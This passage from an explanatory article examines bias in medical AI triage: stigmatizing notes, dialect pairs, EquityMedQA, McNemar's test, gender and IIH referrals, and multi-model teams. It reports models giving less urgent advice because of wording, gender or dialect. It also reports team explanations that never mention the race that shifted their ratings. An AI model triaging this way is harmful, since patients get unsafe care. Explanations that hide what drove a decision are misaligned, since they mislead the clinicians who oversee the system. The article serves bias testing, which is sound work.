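Huang and colleagues also tried rewriting, with less success. For each condition, they had the most affected model rewrite the stigmatizing note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep all important clinical information. Rewriting worked less well than having the model reason for longer, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Reasoning helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew, and it made almost no difference to Gemini's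 decisions on the cirrhosis notes with the most such phrases.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That is plausible, but judging from their notes, the rewriter may instead have lacked the facts it needed. It can soften "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea", but it can't supply the missing fact that the man couldn't get a refill. It also can't change "poor effort" back to movement "limited by discomfort". The prompt rightly forbids making up an explanation. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the patient's account contained all or nearly all of the original facts, so a good rewrite could recover what the model needed.

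The two tasks also require different skills. A patient's worries about money are fairly easy to leave out because they are a different subject from the symptoms. In a doctor's note, a word such as "refused" expresses both a judgement and a fact, so removing it could also remove a clinical fact that the model was told to preserve.

Other research suggests that recognising stigmatizing language depends heavily on training. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (2026), Xavier, Carrington and Lambert tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes without training them for the task. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026), accuracy ranged from 56% on plan-of-care notes to 69% on emergency notes. The models often misclassified neutral descriptions of complicated illnesses as judgements.

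By contrast, *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports 97.2% accuracy for a similarly small Llama model after training on labelled intensive care notes. That study focused on patients with addictions, so its model may not detect the subtler doubt in a note about knee pain. Still, a hospital could use a trained detector to flag phrases for a rewriter, instead of relying on the rewriter to find them.

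The studies also judged success differently. Singh and colleagues emphasise the gap, on which rewriting does clearly better than reasoning, but the two methods tie on accuracy for patients' accounts. Huang and colleagues measured how far treatment fell below its level for the neutral note. Their models were also much more capable than the small ones Singh and colleagues tested, and may have gained more from extra reasoning. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

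An experiment could show which explanation matters most. Clinicians would rewrite Huang and colleagues' stigmatizing notes without seeing the neutral originals, and the models would then choose treatments based on the rewrites. If the models recommended the same care as for the neutral notes, the stigmatizing notes must have contained enough facts, and the models' own rewrites must have failed because they left judgemental wording in place or lost information. If care stayed less intensive with the clinicians' rewrites, the stigmatizing notes probably lacked facts that no rewriter could restore. A hospital would then have to ask the patient, or the colleague who wrote the note, what had happened.

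## How to test a medical model for subtle bias

Before using a triage assistant, which reads a patient's account and suggests how soon the patient needs care, a hospital could test it on a published benchmark such as EquityMedQA. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) introduced this benchmark in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. Its seven datasets contain 4,619 examples, and many of the questions are designed to provoke biased answers. People rate the model's written answers for six kinds of bias, such as stereotypical language or a failure to correct a prejudiced premise. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers that Google's Med-PaLM 2 gave to these questions, compared with 3.0% for ordinary health questions. The results depend on who rates the answers, since on one mixed set physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%.

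Two of the seven EquityMedQA datasets consist of matched pairs, but the pairs differ in a stated identity or a circumstance such as where the patient lives. None of the seven focuses on dialect or doubting verbs, so EquityMedQA mainly tests for overt bias. It is also used to rate written answers, whereas a triage assistant makes a decision. Pfohl and colleagues say that their approach doesn't replace tests designed for a particular use and population, so the hospital will have to build its own tests.

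### The decision and the pairs

Suppose the assistant reads patients' messages and chooses between the emergency department, a visit the same day, an appointment within a week, and care at home. The hospital wants to know whether it gives less urgent advice to people who write in AAE. (To test a doubting verb in doctors' notes, the hospital could follow the same steps with "reports" and "insists".)

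It is safest to start with real messages by AAE speakers, used with permission and without identifying details. Someone fluent in both dialects then writes an SAE version of each. For example, if a patient writes, "My chest be hurting when I climb the stairs," the SAE version "My chest hurts whenever I climb the stairs" keeps the habitual meaning, but "My chest is hurting" could describe a single attack, which a doctor might treat differently.

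Other AAE speakers should check whether the two versions mean the same thing and whether a patient would plausibly write them. Clinicians should check that both contain the same medical facts. They can then judge how urgent each case is from a plain list of those facts, so that their reactions to dialect don't affect the judgment. The hospital should fix or drop any disputed pair before it sees the model's output.

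Each case also needs a version in casual SAE, with the same sort of spelling and punctuation as the AAE message. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a reaction to AAE from a reaction to informal writing.

### How many answers change anyway

A model may give different answers to the same message on different runs. Young and Matthews (2026) measured this in *EQUITRIAGE* by having Gemini 3 Flash rate 500 emergency cases twice on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Only 2 of the 499 valid pairs of ratings (0.4%) differed. When they swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases, 11.7% of the ratings changed.

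But a harmless edit had at least as large an effect, as with the reworded medical exam questions. When Young and Matthews replaced names with others typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", 18.5% of Gemini's ratings changed. The name test ran on a different cloud service from the main test, which may explain some of those changes.

DeepSeek-V3.1 ran on one service throughout, so its results are easier to interpret. Swapping the name alone changed 9.9% of its ratings, almost as many as swapping both name and gender (12.0%). But the changes from swapping the name alone were balanced in direction, whereas when both were swapped, the woman's version got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man's.

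NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super changed 43.8% of its ratings when gender and name changed, far more than any other model in the study. But it seems more unstable than biased, because the changes went against men only slightly more often than against women.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the changes in advice go in one direction more often than chance would explain. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a message in AAE and its casual SAE version. The assistant gives both messages the same advice in 800 pairs, gives the AAE version less urgent advice in 120, and gives it more urgent advice in 80.

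If dialect had no consistent effect, each of the 200 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would expect 100 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or about 7.1. The observed 120 is 20 above that, which is about 2.8 standard deviations. With b changes towards less urgent care and c towards more, the general formula is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (120 − 80) / √200 ≈ 2.8

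A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. (Strictly, McNemar's test is for decisions with two options, such as emergency or not. Statisticians call it a sign test when it counts moves up and down a longer scale, but the arithmetic is the same.)

With the same proportions in 100 pairs, the result is much weaker:

| | 1,000 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent in AAE | 120 | 12 |
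| More urgent in AAE | 80 | 8 |
| z | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Net shift towards less urgent care | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.2 to 6.8 | −4.7 to 12.7 |

The smaller test doesn't show that the assistant is fair. Its interval includes a shift of zero, but also a shift three times as large as the one observed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of the observed size, the hospital would need about 980 pairs.

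The 800 unchanged pairs don't affect z. If there were 9,800 of them, z would still be 2.8, but the net shift would be only 0.4 points, so the hospital should report both.

Random variation between runs makes a real bias harder to detect because it adds changes in both directions. If 100 of the 200 changes were noise, 50 each way, removing them would leave 70 changes in one direction and 30 in the other, and raise z to 4. The hospital can reduce the noise by running every version several times and using the median answer.

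The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so the formula will overstate the certainty if the hospital gets its 1,000 pairs by rewording 50 cases 20 times each.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Someone who tries enough measures and subgroups will find a significant result, or a reassuring one. Before running the assistant, the hospital should write down its main comparison, the number of pairs, the smallest shift it considers important and the subgroups it will examine. It should also decide how to count refusals, since advising one version of a patient but not the other is a difference in treatment.

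Young and Matthews set their thresholds in advance, but their main measure, demographic parity in the two most urgent levels, turned out to be too insensitive. They accepted any gap below 5 percentage points between women and men, and all five models passed with the standard prompt. DeepSeek passed with a gap of 2.4 points, even though its changed ratings went against women about twice as often as against men. After seeing two models pass, Young and Matthews revised one of their four hypotheses to use more sensitive measures, and they disclosed the revision.

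They also broke the results down by eight kinds of complaint. In DeepSeek's chest pain cases, the woman's version got the less urgent rating 91 times and the man's version 10 times, a z of about 8. With 40 comparisons (eight complaints in five models), a z of 2.1 for one complaint could easily be chance, but a z of 8 is far too large to be chance.

### Bias or clinical relevance

A significant difference can still be medically justified. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same complaint of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes, varying only the patient's stated age and gender. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency department, first for men and then for women, out of 30 runs for each.

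| Age | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23%, 0% | 97%, 7% | 67%, 7% |
| 38 | 33%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 93%, 73% |
| 65 | 90%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), raised pressure inside the skull without a known cause. The condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. The models tended to diagnose IIH in young women and recommend a doctor's appointment. For young men, they more often raised the possibility of a tumour or other mass and recommended emergency care.

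The difference in how the models refer men and women may be reasonable, because gender is real evidence about the cause. Suppose that among 100,000 young men and 100,000 young women, 10 people of each gender have a mass, while 5 men and 40 women have IIH. If these were the only two causes of the symptoms, a man with them would have a 67% chance of having a mass and a woman a 20% chance. The gap in emergency referrals also disappeared at age 65, when IIH is rare. We would expect that if the models followed medical statistics, but not if they simply gave less weight to women's symptoms.

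Wong didn't compare the models with clinicians, so the mistake could be that the models send too many young men to the emergency department. Many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women also called for urgent evaluation, but the study recorded only whether the model recommended emergency care, an appointment or self-care.

The models arguably made an error, because IIH can cause permanent loss of sight, and the 10 women with a mass in the invented population need help as quickly as the 10 men do. All three models gave men and women similar severity scores, between 7 and 9 out of 10. Wong argues that triage should depend on whether the patient needs to be seen urgently, whatever the most likely diagnosis is.

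Claude's answers suggest an error. It diagnosed IIH in all of the 25-year-old women but sent only 7% of them to the emergency department, while it diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women and sent all of them. It is hard to see why the same disease would be less urgent at 25 than at 38.

The diagnosis doesn't fully explain the gap in referrals, either. GPT diagnosed IIH in 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a much smaller difference than in referrals. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the young women but referred none of them to the emergency department. All 30 runs in each group used the same message, so the results may not extend to other symptoms.

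Separating urgency from diagnosis would settle much of this. Urgency depends on how likely each cause is and how much harm a delay would do if that cause were the right one. Here is the calculation with invented probabilities and two possible views of IIH, where harm runs from 0 to 10:

| Cause | Probability: man, woman | Harm of delay if IIH is dangerous | Harm of delay if IIH can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
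| Mass | 30%, 10% | 10 | 10 |
| IIH | 20%, 50% | 8 | 2 |
| Migraine | 50%, 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm: man, woman | | 5.1, 5.4 | 3.9, 2.4 |

If IIH is nearly as dangerous as a mass, the woman needs care at least as soon as the man, and sending her home to book an appointment is an error even if IIH is the most likely diagnosis. A lower referral rate for women is justified if treatment for IIH can safely wait. To settle the dispute, clinicians can estimate the harm of delay for each disease without knowing the patient's gender.

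A tester can then add the same list of causes and probabilities to both versions of the case. If the gap disappears, the model was probably using gender to estimate the diagnosis, and the tester can use the clinicians' figures to check whether that justified the gap. If the gap remains, gender is affecting urgency in some other way.

The same method works for dialect. AAE gives some information about a patient's race, and a few diseases, such as sickle cell disease, are more common among Black Americans. But if the assistant treats chest pain when climbing stairs as less urgent when the patient describes it in AAE, anyone defending that difference would have to give a medical reason why the patient can wait longer.

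### Invented patients and real records

A tester who invents vignettes can control every fact but can't compare the model's answers with what happened to a real patient. Invented vignettes also leave out much of what a nurse notices. Young and Matthews built their cases from real hospital records, but they still warn that they were not testing triage itself, because the text omitted the patient's appearance, breathing and ability to walk.

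In *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used later outcomes to decide which answers were right. They paired emergency patients from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose whom to prioritise, and with neutral records they all picked the patient at higher risk much more often than chance.

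The researchers then added details to the records, such as frequent emergency visits or a history of psychiatric emergencies. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording caused more harmful shifts than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that wording mattered more than stated identity.

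Changing the wording could also change the facts, as it did in Huang and colleagues' notes. One neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatizing counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today".

Using outcomes doesn't fully solve this problem, because the researchers added the details themselves. Suppose people who visit 17 times a year really deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. A model that gave them lower priority would then usually be right, but this design would count every such change as harmful. To check whether the detail is useful evidence, researchers could give the models each patient's true number of visits and see whether this makes their predictions of deterioration better or worse.

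Outcomes also depend on how staff treated the patient, so they can reflect earlier prejudice. If staff are slow to treat frequent visitors, more of those patients will deteriorate. A very sick patient who is treated quickly may recover and look like a low-risk case. Outcomes are still better evidence than the urgency levels nurses recorded, which may contain the bias being tested for.

For dialect, the hospital could use both kinds of evidence. The matched pairs would show whether AAE changes the advice. Past patient messages, linked to the patients' outcomes, would show how often the assistant gave AAE speakers advice that was not urgent enough. Ordinary medical records would help little, because staff usually paraphrase what patients say.

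### Testing the whole product

A triage assistant also has instructions, forms and perhaps several models working together, any of which can change the result. In Young and Matthews' study, asking DeepSeek to reason step by step increased the share of ratings that changed with the patient's gender and name from 12.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that had tested the same model with a different prompt would have learned little about the bias in its own assistant.

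Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, tested seven chatbots on childhood obesity through their public websites, because parents would use them that way. They ran each prompt three times in a new conversation. But companies can change a website's settings without notice, which makes the results hard to repeat. A hospital can reduce this problem by requiring its supplier to keep the version fixed and by repeating the test after every update.

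A product can also pass a test that varies the patient's stated identity but fail one that varies the wording of the case. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, on 60 cases in 16 variations each. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. When relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its recommendations shifted markedly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). Race and gender had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), although a study with 60 cases could miss small effects.

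Some medical systems have several models exchange answers on a case before reaching a decision. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of five copies of the same model on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. It covered five models, each with four arrangements for which copies could read each other's answers. All 20 set-ups rated cases as more urgent on average when the patient was described as Black rather than White. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on the Emergency Severity Index. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five patients in 100 up by one level.

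More urgent care for Black patients might seem harmless, or even a useful correction. Young and Matthews cite research in which emergency staff rated African American patients as less urgent than matched White patients. Wang and colleagues reply that emergency departments have limited capacity, that unnecessary tests and admissions can hurt patients, and that care should depend on what a patient needs. Their cases can't show whether a correction is warranted, because we would need to know whether Black patients deteriorate more often than White patients with the same recorded symptoms. Either way, the hospital should test for shifts in both directions, not just the one it expects.

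Someone reading a team's decision about one patient is unlikely to notice this bias. In one case, three of the five models initially rated the Black version of the patient more urgent than the White version. The other two then joined them, so the final record contained a unanimous, plausible decision. When the researchers had two of the models explain their answers, the Black and White versions got different final ratings in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

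Testing each model alone on both versions would have shown that it favoured the Black version, but not how large the gap would be in a team. Mistral's gap grew from 0.058 to 0.069 when all team members read each other's answers, and shrank from 0.056 to 0.025 when they communicated through one central member. Wang and colleagues say that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias, but some of the increases are tiny. Qwen3's gap rose from 0.044 to 0.047 in one arrangement, equivalent to one rating moving by one level in 360 paired runs. All 20 gaps run in the same direction, which is firmer evidence, though the set-ups aren't independent because they used the same 120 cases.

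Telling the model that wrote the final decision to be fair, or hiding words about race from it, changed the gap only slightly, by at most about 0.02, because the other members' ratings already reflected race. Telling every member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 set-ups. Removing race from the case before any member saw it worked because it made the two versions identical, and accuracy barely changed.

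The hospital can't delete dialect from a message so easily. It could give some members of a team the patient's own words and others an SAE version, as Wang and colleagues gave each member a different demographic version of the patient. Their method reduced the gap between members by 67% to 94% when everyone could read everyone else's answers, but widened it in three of the five models when each member read only the previous member's answer. Nobody has shown that the method works for dialect, so the hospital would have to run its 1,000 pairs through the modified team and compare the final advice again.
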